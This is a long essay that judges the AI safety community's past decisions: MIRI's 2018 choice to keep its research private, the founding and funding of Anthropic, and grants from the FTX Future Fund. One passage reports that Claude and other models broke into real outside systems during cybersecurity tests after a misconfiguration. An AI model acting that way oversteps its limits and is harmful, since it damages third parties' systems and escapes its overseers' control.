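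Yudkowsky, a frequent critic of OpenAI, liked a 2020 paper in which Christiano's team used RLHF to summarise text and measured how the method fails when a model is optimised too heavily. When someone mentioned this in the comments on Ngo's essay, a reply, apparently from Ngo, conceded that the work may have been "a reasonable bet at the time". This defence is stronger for the 2017 work on robots and games than for the summarising project, which Christiano's team polished until it seemed ready for production. By then, GPT-2 and GPT-3 had made it much easier to see who would want to use it.

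## MIRI's 2018 decision to keep its research private

OpenAI published its work on RLHF, and other laboratories could copy it. By contrast, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) on 22 November 2018 that most of MIRI's results would stay inside the organisation unless someone decided to release them. In the same post he described a new kind of research that MIRI had begun the year before. Starting this research and keeping results private were separate decisions, made for different reasons. MIRI could have done the new research in public, or made its older research private. It is easy to treat the two decisions as one mistake because the new research later failed and the public never saw most of it.

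### The research bet

MIRI believed that AI built with the usual methods would be too opaque to align. Those methods rely on gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters little by little to reduce its errors, without anyone having to understand the result. MIRI hoped to find a different basis for building AI that would be transparent by design. It also planned experiments on some of the deeper alignment problems.

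Soares called the goal "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity, which confused him at age ten, as it had confused the best mathematicians of 1700. By 20 he was no longer confused, because he had learned concepts that later mathematicians worked out. He thought everyone, himself included, was still confused in this way about what it means to aim a powerful AI at a goal.

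MIRI (2017) had already told donors that it was exploring new directions, and by late 2018 it wanted to expand them quickly. The new work could use good software engineers, whereas the old work had needed an unusual kind of mathematician. Many of the staff were also alarmed by how fast machine learning was moving. MIRI (2018) reported spending $2.1 million in 2017 and forecast $3.5 million for 2018 and $4.8 million for 2019. It spent just over $3.75 million in 2018 and about $7.4 million in 2020. If the 2019 forecast was right, MIRI spent about $16 million from 2018 to 2020, roughly half of what Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, and only part of MIRI's spending went to the new directions.

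Soares claimed only that the approach had "a shot" at success, and he guessed that most outsiders would see no practical use in it. But he also wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon", and that forecast was wrong.

### Why MIRI kept its results private

One reason was that an insight about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares illustrated this with two mathematical ideas. Interval arithmetic calculates with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number, to show how large the error could be. It doesn't make any calculation faster, so publishing it couldn't speed up AI. Probability theory was central to how people discovered machine learning, even though it can't sort pictures of cats by itself. Soares couldn't tell whether MIRI's results would be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory, and he thought it might take five or ten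 years to see where an idea led, so he concluded that MIRI should be slow to publish.

The same worry was hindering the research. Soares and his colleagues noticed themselves shying away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't had time to check. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that the discussions would stay private. Under the new rule, researchers could tell colleagues about an idea first and consider its safety only when someone wanted to publish it. The evidence for this benefit is thin, since it consists of researchers' impressions of their own thinking, but MIRI had at least tried the arrangement before adopting it.

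Soares also thought publishing took a lot of time and did little good. Machine learning researchers weren't using MIRI's theories, and readers of its papers often misunderstood why it had written them. He compared MIRI's unfinished ideas to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into equations.

MIRI's research could be both too obscure to be worth sharing and too dangerous to share if its ideas were useless at first and became powerful after years of work, as probability theory did. The danger then depended on having those years, and Soares accepted that MIRI's ideas would have little time to affect capabilities if deep learning was already on the brink of AGI. His colleagues disagreed about how much time was left, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if AGI was close. That seems a sensible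 precaution, given how little anyone could prove about scaling in November 2018.

### Objections and donors

MIRI knew the main objections, because Soares listed them himself. The rule would make it harder to hire people, get useful criticism and raise money, and researchers elsewhere would miss what they might have learned from MIRI. Soares expected these drawbacks to be "substantial", and they were why MIRI had not adopted the rule years earlier. By 2018 the rule seemed workable because money was less scarce and MIRI no longer thought outreach was what it did best.

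According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, MIRI was the first prominent group to stop openly publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step was useful if only because it would show others what happens when an organisation does this.

A month later, an annual review of AI safety charities described a dilemma for donors. Those who fund researchers who say their work is important and secret may be paying charlatans, but refusing to fund them gives researchers a reason to reveal dangerous ideas to get money. The review also listed possible explanations for MIRI's silence, including that it had nothing worth publishing or that its staff enjoyed feeling they had exciting secrets. It added that if MIRI was hiding its best work, the whole field would look less productive and attract fewer newcomers.

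As a partial remedy, the review suggested that major donors read the private work and vouch for it to everyone else. The writer saw no sign that MIRI had arranged this. Doing so would have sacrificed little secrecy, and Soares had mentioned sharing results selectively with trusted groups.

After the next year's review, one reader replied that outsiders had hardly checked MIRI's work even when it was public. Christiano and Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in these debates, had doubted the approach, but neither was likely to prove that it failed. The reader had struggled for years to follow MIRI's papers until two MIRI researchers explained the ideas well, and so didn't mind waiting again. This supports Soares's comparison with Faraday. It also suggests that MIRI lost less outside criticism than one might assume, though two capable sceptics can still help a small organisation working on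 an unproven theory. The reader still thought the secrecy was bad for recruitment and public discussion.

Some donors were already relying on trust before the 2018 rule. *Another take with more links* reports a personal donation of $10,000 to MIRI, based partly on private information. Another early donor had seen MIRI's researchers repeatedly fail to explain why decision theory mattered to AI safety, then succeed more than a year later. This donor took that as evidence that the researchers could be right about things they couldn't yet explain, and was also encouraged that MIRI was getting better at explaining its work. Later donors would have much less of this sort of evidence under the rule.

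Donors kept giving despite the decision. The fundraiser that began four days after the announcement raised $946,981 from 345 people (MIRI, 2018), meeting its first target of $500,000 but missing its second of $1.2 million. MIRI had 16% fewer donors in 2018 than in 2017, according to its review of the year, but the decision can't explain much of that drop. About $4.3 million of the year's $5.1 million had arrived by 25 November, and a cryptocurrency boom had increased donations in 2017. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $1.4 million in 2018 and $4.38 million in 2020.

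### How the research ended

MIRI became less hopeful over time. Looking back on 2018, it called its progress on the new directions "steady and significant", though much slower than it would have liked. In December 2019 it still saw steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project he had been most excited about "has, at this point, largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep putting their main efforts into it. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) described this more gently as "less concrete progress than we expected".

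Soares didn't know whether MIRI had done the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory behind the work was wrong. MIRI stopped partly because progress was slow, and slow progress is no use if AGI arrives first. Some staff left and others tried to rescue parts of the project. Most of MIRI's research remained private by default.

By January 2024 MIRI had changed its purpose from alignment research to policy and public advocacy. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) that alignment research was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. In November 2026 MIRI launched an advertising campaign against superintelligence, with plans to show a video in cinemas. rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, welcomed the effort but complained that the video never explained why superintelligence would be dangerous. In 2018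 Soares had said that MIRI was "simply and only" trying to make research progress, and had given this as a reason for secrecy. MIRI now needs the public to believe its warnings, so a visible research record would be more useful to it than it expected in 2018.

One clear virtue of the new directions as a research bet was that they failed in a way a funder of long shots can accept. In the comments on Ngo's *What just happened?*, Wei Dai criticised MIRI's strategic judgment, citing its earlier plan to build a self-improving AI with a small team. A reply, apparently from Ngo, said that MIRI's plan at least "failed gracefully", because it began with trying to understand intelligence instead of spending heavily on systems nobody understood. The failure in 2020 fits that description. MIRI lost money and several years of talented people's time, but there is no sign that the failure made AI more dangerous.

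### What the failure says about the rule

If MIRI's secrecy kept dangerous results from people who would have misused them, nothing visible would have happened, just as if the results had been worthless. But the drawbacks of secrecy were plain to anyone who wanted to read the work or decide whether to fund it. So the experiment that Clark hoped to learn from could reveal these drawbacks much more easily than any harm that secrecy prevented.

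The research's failure makes it less likely that MIRI was hiding anything powerful, because ideas that didn't work for MIRI probably wouldn't have helped anyone else much. But MIRI had to choose its privacy rule before it knew this, and the rule wasn't foolish just because the precaution may have turned out to be unnecessary.

The failure is more relevant to another of Soares's claims. He predicted that the rule would cause "a significant net speed-up" in MIRI's research, which then went too slowly to continue. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, just as one failed grant is weak evidence against a hits-based funder. Knowing why the research failed would help more, but Soares couldn't say whether the theory was wrong or the problem was simply too hard. Secrecy would deserve some of the blame if the theory was wrong, because an outside critic might have noticed sooner, but almost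 none if the problem was too hard.

The best evidence would be the private work itself. Someone MIRI trusts who had no part in the project could read the old notes and judge whether publishing them would have helped anyone build more capable AI. That would test MIRI's original fear directly, and the reviewer could publish a verdict without revealing the ideas.

A few other secrets have been easier to assess. Ngo reports that the researcher known as Janus discovered chain-of-thought prompting more than a year before it became widely known, and avoided publicising it for fear of speeding up AI. This technique gets a language model to write out its reasoning step by step. It turned out to be important, but other people found it anyway, so Janus's silence can have delayed its spread by a year or so at most.

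The rule was defensible given what MIRI knew in 2018. MIRI had a plausible danger in mind, had tried working in private, and openly stated the drawbacks. Its main mistake was not arranging an independent check on whether the secrecy was working or the secrets were worth keeping. The rule also weakened the existing checks. MIRI couldn't tell what it would later disclose, so it stopped publishing predictions of its own progress.

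### Credit for restraint, and requests for a list

Ngo views MIRI's rule more favorably. In *What just happened?* he argues that improving the world sometimes requires enough integrity to move away from money, prestige or power, and he gives the rule as an example. His praise doesn't depend on how the research turned out, so outcome bias can't explain it. But he is praising the motive, which doesn't show that the policy was good.

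The sacrifice was also smaller than Ngo's example suggests. MIRI waited until it could afford to keep its research private, expected the research to go faster as a result, and roughly doubled its spending over the next two years. It probably lost prestige, though. One later commenter observed that MIRI no longer led the debate on AI safety despite its head start, and partly attributed this to how little it had published.

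Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, replied to Ngo that people get almost no credit for steps they don't take. In early 2023 his group had discussed ways to get more out of language models, such as giving them space to work through a problem. The group left the ideas unpublished to avoid advancing capabilities, and later had trouble keeping staff and raising money. If funders reward only what they can see, groups that hold back will tend to shrink while others grow. That is a good reason to look for ways to credit restraint, but funders still need some way to distinguish groups that withheld results from groups that had none.

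Donors were still raising this problem with MIRI around the start of 2026. One forum user asked for a list of its outputs and budgets over several years. For any project too dangerous to describe, the user suggested giving the hours spent, the general type of work and whether it was still going. A MIRI employee replied that MIRI published no complete list because it wanted the freedom to try many unusual things without justifying each one, not because of secrecy. The employee added that donors who preferred a clearly defined product should give it less. Asked which projects had succeeded, the employee named MIRI's earlier mathematical work and its recent book on the dangers of superintelligence. The employee also said that a large research push, dated to 2020 and 2021, had been "absolutely the right bet" but had produced essentially nothing.

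If this was the project Soares gave up on in December 2020, the dates are wrong, and outsiders have no list to check them against. The employee's verdict may well be right, and it is fair for MIRI to seek donors who accept a low chance of success. But the user had asked for hours and general descriptions, which MIRI could supply for a failed project without revealing any ideas.

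## Support for the founding of Anthropic in 2021

MIRI kept its results private partly because it feared helping people build more powerful AI. Anthropic's founders thought safety researchers needed powerful AI to study, so some of those researchers should build it. According to Longterm Wiki, Dario Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020. He, his sister Daniela and five other former OpenAI staff started the company in early 2021.

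Some people in the AI safety community bought shares in Anthropic, some took jobs there or told others to, and some vouched for the founders. Distinguishing these kinds of support is useful because money is much easier to replace than a good reputation.

### Shares, jobs and endorsements

On 28 May, Anthropic (2021) announced its first funding round, of $124 million. Jaan Tallinn led it, and the other investors included Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. The announcement doesn't list how much each investor paid. Tallinn and Moskovitz were buying equity and stood to profit if Anthropic did well, whereas Open Philanthropy had received no equity for its grant to OpenAI. One critic later wrote that Karnofsky had advised Moskovitz to invest. If so, the conflict of interest was greater than in 2017, because Karnofsky was now married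 to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

In 2022, Anthropic raised $580 million in a second round, almost five times as much as in the first. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the round, and Tallinn invested again. Tallinn later said that $500 million came from FTX, for shares without voting rights. That is 71% of what Anthropic raised in the two rounds. FTX's administrators sold the shares after the exchange collapsed. Anthropic already had about 40 staff and a body of research when FTX invested, so FTX deserves neither credit nor blame for the company's existence.

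Anthropic needed researchers as well as money. One researcher who joined in 2021 has written that joining seemed, and still seems, an "extraordinarily good way" to help AI go well. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours recommended Anthropic to engineers, and was still doing so in 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks that Tallinn co-founded, published *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), a friendly two-hour interview, with a link to the company's job openings.

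### The case for another laboratory

The founders' main argument was about research. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Dario Amodei said that models can suddenly gain abilities that scaling laws don't predict. In his example, a model with five billion parameters always failed to add two three-digit numbers, while one with 100 billion got the answer right 70% or 80% of the time. Safety problems also changed with size. Daniela Amodei said that small models gave confused answers to questions they couldn't handle, but larger ones might keep defending a false answer. A researcher who studied only small models could miss that problem.

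Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which set out the strategy at length two years after the founding, added that outside access to someone else's model wouldn't be enough. Researchers need the model itself to look inside it or retrain it. The essay also argued that some safety methods work only on large models, and that if such models are very dangerous, people would need to study them to prove it.

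This is a good argument for letting safety researchers work on large models, but OpenAI and DeepMind already had large models and safety teams. The founders said they left because their "focused bet" on scaling and safety was one project within a larger organisation, and they wanted every strategic decision to serve it. Outsiders in 2021 couldn't easily check how much OpenAI had held them back.

The founders also hoped to set an example and influence policy. Daniela Amodei had worked at the payments company Stripe, where she was aware every day of the checks on the company, and it amazed her that AI had so few. She wanted standards bodies to define what a safe model looks like. Anthropic was a public benefit corporation. She said this protected it from shareholders' lawsuits if it put its public mission ahead of profit, for example by holding back a model to do more safety research. However,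 nothing she described would force the directors to make that choice.

The obvious drawback of founding Anthropic was that it added another competitor. Dario Amodei answered that Anthropic shouldn't race ahead or build models "way bigger" than other organisations did, and should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". He also noted that DeepMind, Google and groups in China, South Korea and Israel had built models like GPT-3. If so many organisations were already building them, one more might make little difference to the race or to the example the others followed.

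### What people thought Anthropic had promised

Some supporters believed Anthropic had promised more restraint than this. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about a model Anthropic released in 2024, reports Moskovitz's impression that Amodei had committed the company "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Branwen spoke to Amodei in late October 2022 and understood that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research, but release only second-best ones and wait for someone else to move first. A commenter on a forum copy of the 2023 essay *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* had heard from an employee that Anthropic wanted to stay near the front on capabilities, but not at the very front.

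Under Branwen's version, Anthropic could own the strongest model in the world as long as the public couldn't use it, but the employee's version would rule this out.

Anthropic's public statements were weaker than any of them. In the 2021 announcement, Amodei said the goal was research that would let the company build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy them. Anthropic said in a 2023 essay that it generally didn't publish capabilities research because it didn't want to speed up progress. It said it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research before releasing it, and begun to deploy it now that "the gap between it and the public state of the art" was smaller. Some gap still remained, and the comment under the forum copy of the essay objected that Claude seemed to be ahead of anything public when it came out.

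The dispute flared up in 2024, when Anthropic launched Claude 3, whose test scores and marketing surprised people who thought the company had promised to hold back. An employee who joined in 2023 said they had basically never heard of such a promise, despite long involvement in the community. Someone replied that another employee had confidently called the idea widespread in 2022. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes it as Anthropic's "vibe around 2022" rather than a hard public commitment, which seems the best reading of the evidence.

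A leaked pitch deck added to the suspicion. In it, Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. One critic argued that if Amodei had told investors this while telling Moskovitz that he would avoid a meaningful lead, he must have lied to one of them. Someone, apparently Branwen, replied that a company can be far ahead without releasing its best model. This is correct, but it would hardly reassure someone who had supported Anthropic in order to slow the race.

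The dispute bears more on later supporters than on the 2021 investors. Branwen's conversation took place 17 months after the first round was announced, and the date of Moskovitz's isn't public. People who joined or recommended Anthropic in 2022 and 2023 are more likely to have relied on what they heard. A promise that spreads by word of mouth can attract supporters without binding anyone. Anthropic could have ended the confusion by publishing a sentence on its website, and supporters could have asked it to do so.

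### Objections and refusals

Anthropic invited Wei Dai to invest in its first round, at a valuation of $1 billion, and he declined. In 2025 he explained that he hadn't wanted to signal that another AI lab was a good idea, or that its leaders were likely to be careful enough. He thought Anthropic had invited people from the community partly to gain their implicit approval. He had also considered that it might have wanted safety-minded investors to hold it to account. But as he remembered it, people like him would have bought shares through a separate company, whose manager would have held all the votes and wasn't known for worrying about AI risk. Anthropic told him this was common among start-ups. He believed that, but knew of other arrangements that would have given investors a vote.

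When someone asked for proof that this had been his reason at the time, Dai could point to nothing earlier than a statement from 2023. He had turned the shares down in 2021 but didn't publicly explain why until after ChatGPT came out. He said he had formed his view of Amodei's thinking from the private "big blob of compute" document and had thought it would be bad etiquette to discuss it in public. He also said the document had helped prompt his 2019 essay about how much discussion was happening in private. That gives his account some support, though it doesn't show what he thought of the investment.

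Tallinn also had doubts. He recalled that the risk of signalling approval made him hesitate, and that he discussed the question with Soares and Yudkowsky around that time. He didn't say what they advised.

The main danger of founding Anthropic was that it would intensify the race between AI laboratories. Hoffman had published this argument in 2017 about a second strong laboratory, and it applies just as well to a third. An investor in 2021 could have sided with Christiano, who had disputed the argument, but couldn't have said that nobody had thought of the problem.

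Most of the detailed criticism came later. Andy Matuschak complains in his note *Anthropic*, a response to the 2023 essay, that the essay never discusses the enormous incentives to accelerate that the founders, funders and employees would all face. Anyone could have pointed out this specific mechanism in 2021, but Matuschak did so after Anthropic had begun to release products.

A 2025 forum essay argues that the founders sped up AI twice, first by scaling GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI and then by starting a competitor. Investors had the facts behind the first charge, since Anthropic's 2021 announcement lists GPT-3 and scaling laws among the team's earlier work. The journalist Karen Hao has since reported that at OpenAI, Amodei wanted to scale the language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately. That is close to the policy Branwen heard about in 2022. The second charge depends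 largely on how Anthropic behaved after 2021, so it is much less useful for judging the people who backed the company that year.

### Whether the money would have come anyway

Tallinn defends his investment by saying that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money. He thinks that if he had refused, venture capitalists would probably have funded Anthropic from the start, as they did several other companies founded by people from OpenAI, and perhaps at a better valuation. His general policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He adds that if AI progresses faster, his donations are needed more and his AI shares would presumably do well.

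One critic of investors in Anthropic argued that this sort of defence fails, partly because early investors are harder to replace than later ones. The critic also argued that much of Anthropic's early talent came because people in AI safety seemed to endorse the company, that an investor who says the company is bad for the world risks exclusion from future rounds, and that shareholders lose money by supporting regulation that would lower the value of their shares. Tallinn accepted that sympathetic investors might have helped Anthropic to recruit, but wasn't sure that they had.

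A rough formula makes it easier to see where they disagree. Suppose *p* is the chance that someone else would have supplied the same money, *H* is the harm Anthropic does with it, *E* is the harm done by the investor's apparent approval, and *G* is the good the investor does with the profits. Investing is worthwhile if

G > (1 − p)H + E.

If *p* is 95%, only a twentieth of *H* counts against the investor. But *p* doesn't reduce *E*, because a venture capitalist with no interest in safety couldn't have given the same approval. Tallinn therefore has a strong defence against criticism for funding Anthropic, but a weak one against criticism for vouching for it. Someone who thinks Anthropic does more good than harm would make *H* negative and probably *E* too, in which case his approval would count in his favour.

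*G* is also uncertain. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, and Tallinn said this limited his donations and made his policy less effective if advanced AI arrives very soon. The grants listed by a fund he supports rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. But his giving also depends on cryptocurrency prices, and about half of it isn't on that list, so the increase can't be attributed to Anthropic.

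Part of Tallinn's account weakens his own defence. He believes the founders didn't want venture capitalists' profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. If that is right, investors like him offered something the founders couldn't easily get elsewhere, and could have asked for something in return, such as a written policy on releases or votes for smaller investors. The 2025 essay suggested an even simpler step for future investments: publishing any concerns first, so that engineers could read them before applying for a job.

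### Which outcome counts

Anthropic has been a huge financial success for its early investors. When asked whether he regretted missing a return of about 350 times his money, Dai said he didn't, partly because he struggled to find uses for money that he was confident would do more good than harm.

Others in the community have plans for the money. The forum post *Most Anthropic equity that will ever be used for longtermist* describes a philanthropic endowment now held mostly in Anthropic shares. Its guess is that these shares are about four times as risky as the broad stock market, and it says that anyone choosing investments afresh would put only a small fraction there. The money could still lose much of its value before it is spent.

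Anthropic had research results early. In 2022 it reported that it had made progress in reverse-engineering small language models and had released a dataset to help other laboratories train models on human preferences. By 2023 it had found a mechanism that seemed to explain much of how models learn from examples in a prompt. According to the 2025 essay, the founders caused a speed-up that no safety advance has been large enough to justify. Settling this would require knowing what the same people would have discovered at OpenAI or in a nonprofit.

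Anthropic looks worse when judged mainly by whether it kept its commitments. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorts models into numbered safety levels and requires stricter precautions for stronger models. It promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025 it treated Claude Opus 4 as a level 3 model without having publicly defined level 4. A spokesperson called the 2023 version "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic changed the policy again in 2026. Such changes would follow from Matuschak's point about incentives, but a company might also rewrite its first rules because it learned they were badly designed.

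In 2026 Anthropic also disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, after a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. Because models from Meta and Google did similar things, the incidents are weak evidence that Anthropic was more careless than the company that might have taken its place. But they count against the hope that a safety-focused laboratory would reliably avoid such failures.

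Anthropic's influence on policy is just as hard to judge. According to a notice on its website, the US government issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) describes a public argument in August between Amodei and Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump administration. Sacks said that a regulatory agency for AI would create long queues for model approval and handicap the United States against China. Anthropic does argue for regulation, as some of its supporters wanted, but that doesn't show it has brought regulation about. In the same exchange, Amodei said the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they hadn't yet delivered on their "big promises to benefit the world".

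The effect on competition probably matters most, but it is the hardest to measure because nobody can observe how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic as a rival. Anthropic had a version of Claude in spring 2022 and didn't release it, so OpenAI set off the chatbot boom that November. Anthropic may have given up a large commercial lead by holding back. By March 2023, however, the comment under the forum copy already described OpenAI and Anthropic as speeding up progress and hype by racing each other.

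### What the 2021 information supported

Anthropic's commercial success fails Wittlin's test, so it is weak evidence about whether backing the company was a good decision. Supporters thought that a successful safety laboratory would do valuable research and set an example, while critics thought that it would intensify the race. Both predictions were about a successful company, so Anthropic's revenue fits them about equally well. The decision to hold Claude back in 2022 and the later changes to the scaling policy are better evidence, because supporters and critics would have expected different choices.

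In May 2021 it was reasonable to believe that safety research on large models was worth doing and that Anthropic's team could do it well. After OpenAI turned to investors, people could also foresee that Anthropic would need far more than $124 million and that later investors would expect a return. Anthropic said in its announcement that it would concentrate on research, but only "in the immediate term".

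This was a fairly good case for a researcher to take a job at Anthropic, since anyone who disliked the company's direction could leave. The case for investing was weaker but still defensible, because the money would probably have come from elsewhere. Public approval needed the most justification, because it was the hardest to replace or take back and depended on trusting the founders to resist pressures already visible at OpenAI. The investors may have asked privately for written limits on how Anthropic would compete, but there is no public sign that they got any.

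## Taking money from the FTX Future Fund in 2022

Sam Bankman-Fried's companies supplied most of the money in Anthropic's second funding round. In 2022 his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, also paid for the FTX Future Fund, which gave about $20 million to AI projects within months of opening. FTX went bankrupt that November, and it turned out that Bankman-Fried had been spending its customers' deposits.

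People often treat three different decisions as the single mistake of "taking FTX money". Researchers and charities accepted grants, a small team ran the fund, and some leaders vouched for Bankman-Fried. A researcher who accepted a grant usually knew much less about him than the leaders did, and had less duty to protect other people from him.

### The fund and its collapse

Bankman-Fried was a famous donor to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the best ways to do good. Many of its members work on AI safety. When the FTX Future Fund launched in February 2022, it said in *Announcing the Future Fund* that it planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and could in principle manage $1 billion. EA Forum's *Future Fund* lists five people who ran the fund, including the philosophers Nick Beckstead and William MacAskill.

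By mid-2022 the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI accounted for 76 of them and 15% of the money. Most of the total, $109 million, went to 41 grants of at least $500,000. Another 119 grants were for less than $50,000 each. The fund let more than 100 outsiders recommend grants from their own budgets, and usually decided on their recommendations within 72 hours. It screened the recommendations mainly for possible harms, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, which would not have revealed a problem with the donor.

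The appeal court's opinion in *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (Parker, 2026) describes how FTX failed. Bankman-Fried had moved billions of dollars of FTX customers' money to Alameda Research, a trading firm he also controlled. On 2 November 2022 a news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet, and customers rushed to withdraw their deposits. FTX couldn't pay them all, and filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The Future Fund's team had resigned the day before (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*).

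In 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. The judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion. The appeals court upheld the verdict in June 2026.

The collapse left some university researchers without money the fund had promised them, while others tried to return grants before anyone could order them to, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report (ABI, 2023). The largest known repayment came from Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that housed about a dozen projects, including 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Effective Ventures announced in its *EV updates* in December 2023 that it had paid the bankruptcy estate $26,786,503, equal to everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

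### The 2018 dispute at Alameda

Bankman-Fried founded Alameda in 2017 with Tara Mac Aulay, a former chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Its early staff and money came largely from the effective altruism movement. Jaan Tallinn, who later led Anthropic's first funding round, lent Alameda $110 million worth of cryptocurrency.

TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023) describes how Alameda's founders fell out. In April 2018, four executives asked Bankman-Fried to resign as chief executive in return for a buyout. In a document prepared for the meeting, they accused him of "gross negligence", misreporting numbers and failing to tell investors about poor results. "Sam will lie, and distort the truth for his own gain," they wrote. He refused, so all four resigned, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees. Naia Bouscal, a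 former Alameda engineer, told TIME that the firm hadn't known how much money it had, and that Bankman-Fried treated its own capital and its trading capital as "all one pool".

Four people told TIME that Mac Aulay and others had taken their concerns to MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky that year. At least three people warned MacAskill in 2018 and 2019. One senior figure wrote in an email at the time that MacAskill had dismissed the worries as "rumor". Bankman-Fried left the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2019, and the Centre didn't explain why when TIME asked.

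MacAskill declined to answer TIME's detailed questions. He said he didn't want to pre-empt an independent investigation and hoped to respond more fully when it was over. Beckstead cited the same investigation, and Karnofsky didn't respond to a list of questions.

Most of TIME's sources were anonymous and spoke after FTX failed, when hindsight bias could easily make old complaints seem prophetic. The planning document and the emails are better evidence because they were written at the time. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022) had also reported the dispute within days of the bankruptcy. These sources show that people made serious accusations, though not that every accusation was true. MacAskill and the others had some reason to doubt them, because internal politics at the Centre had left some leaders distrustful of Mac Aulay.

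### Warnings about character and warnings about theft

None of the people who raised concerns claim to have reported a specific crime or foreseen the scale of the fraud. They couldn't have warned in 2018 that Bankman-Fried was taking FTX customers' deposits, because he didn't start FTX until 2019.

The warnings were still unusually good for objections made at the time. They reached the people who later had to decide whether to take the money, and they came from colleagues who had joined Alameda because they shared its charitable aims, rather than from habitual critics of the movement. They also got part of the mechanism right, since a founder who misleads investors and mixes funds that should be kept separate has the habits that stealing deposits would require, even if most such founders never steal.

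A rough calculation shows how much the warnings should have mattered. Suppose one founder of a cryptocurrency exchange in 100 commits a major fraud, and that fraudulent founders are ten times as likely as honest ones to have had a walkout like Alameda's. The odds of fraud rise from 1:99 to 10:99, which is a probability of

10/109 ≈ 9%.

Both inputs are invented, but they show how someone could have believed the warnings and still thought a major fraud unlikely. A 9% chance of fraud needn't stop a researcher from accepting $30,000, provided they could cope with losing the money. The same chance is a very high risk for someone about to tell others that the founder deserves their trust.

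### What the professionals missed

Many people with more financial expertise than a philosopher missed the fraud too. FTX's backers included Sequoia Capital and SoftBank, and its valuation reached $32 billion, according to Huxiu's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* ("The most regrettable investment in history", 2026). Investors lost $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, on top of the $8 billion that customers lost, according to Neumeister's *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (2026).

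Bankman-Fried had worked hard to deceive them. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda after him, testified that he told her to send a lender a false balance sheet. FTX's head of engineering said Bankman-Fried had him backdate and falsify revenue figures. Parker says Bankman-Fried also assured regulators that customers' money was safe. Accounting firms had audited FTX without exposing the theft.

An examiner working for the bankruptcy court later reached different conclusions about two law firms that had worked closely with FTX. According to Quartz, the examiner found no evidence that Sullivan & Cromwell had known about the fraud. ABA Journal's *Fenwick & West 'closely intersected' with FTX's improper operations and management* reports that the examiner was more critical of Fenwick & West, whose work was connected to the misconduct.

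All this is a good excuse for not discovering the theft, but not for disregarding what people had heard about Bankman-Fried's honesty. Investors relied on figures that he or his staff supplied, and they may never have heard the 2018 warnings, which were a reason to distrust figures from him. A venture capital firm is also a poor model of caution for a charity, because it expects many of its investments to fail and can usually lose no more than it put in. A charity may have to repay money it has already spent, and it can also lose the public's trust.

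A New Yorker essay, *Sam Bankman-Fried, Effective Altruism, and the Question of Complicity*, makes a similar distinction in its subtitle. It says the movement's leaders "had no way to know that FTX would collapse" but had "every incentive to ignore warnings".

### What a grantee could have checked

Zach Robinson became chief executive of Effective Ventures' American charity after FTX collapsed. He writes in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* that Effective Ventures' charities now check the background of anyone who seems likely to give more than $50,000. They also give more weight to judgments of a donor's character, even without evidence of a crime. But their screening tool relies mainly on existing legal investigations and reports of misbehaviour. Robinson thinks even the new checks would probably have missed the fraud, and that finding it would have taken at least an audit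 by financial experts.

If an organisation with its own lawyers would probably have missed the fraud, nobody can reasonably blame a researcher with a small grant for missing it. But a larger charity expecting millions of dollars could have asked who was responsible for managing risk at FTX. Bankman-Fried told the jury that his biggest mistake by far was that FTX had no dedicated risk management team and no chief risk officer. Learning this wouldn't have revealed a theft, but it would have shown the charity that the money depended on a badly run company.

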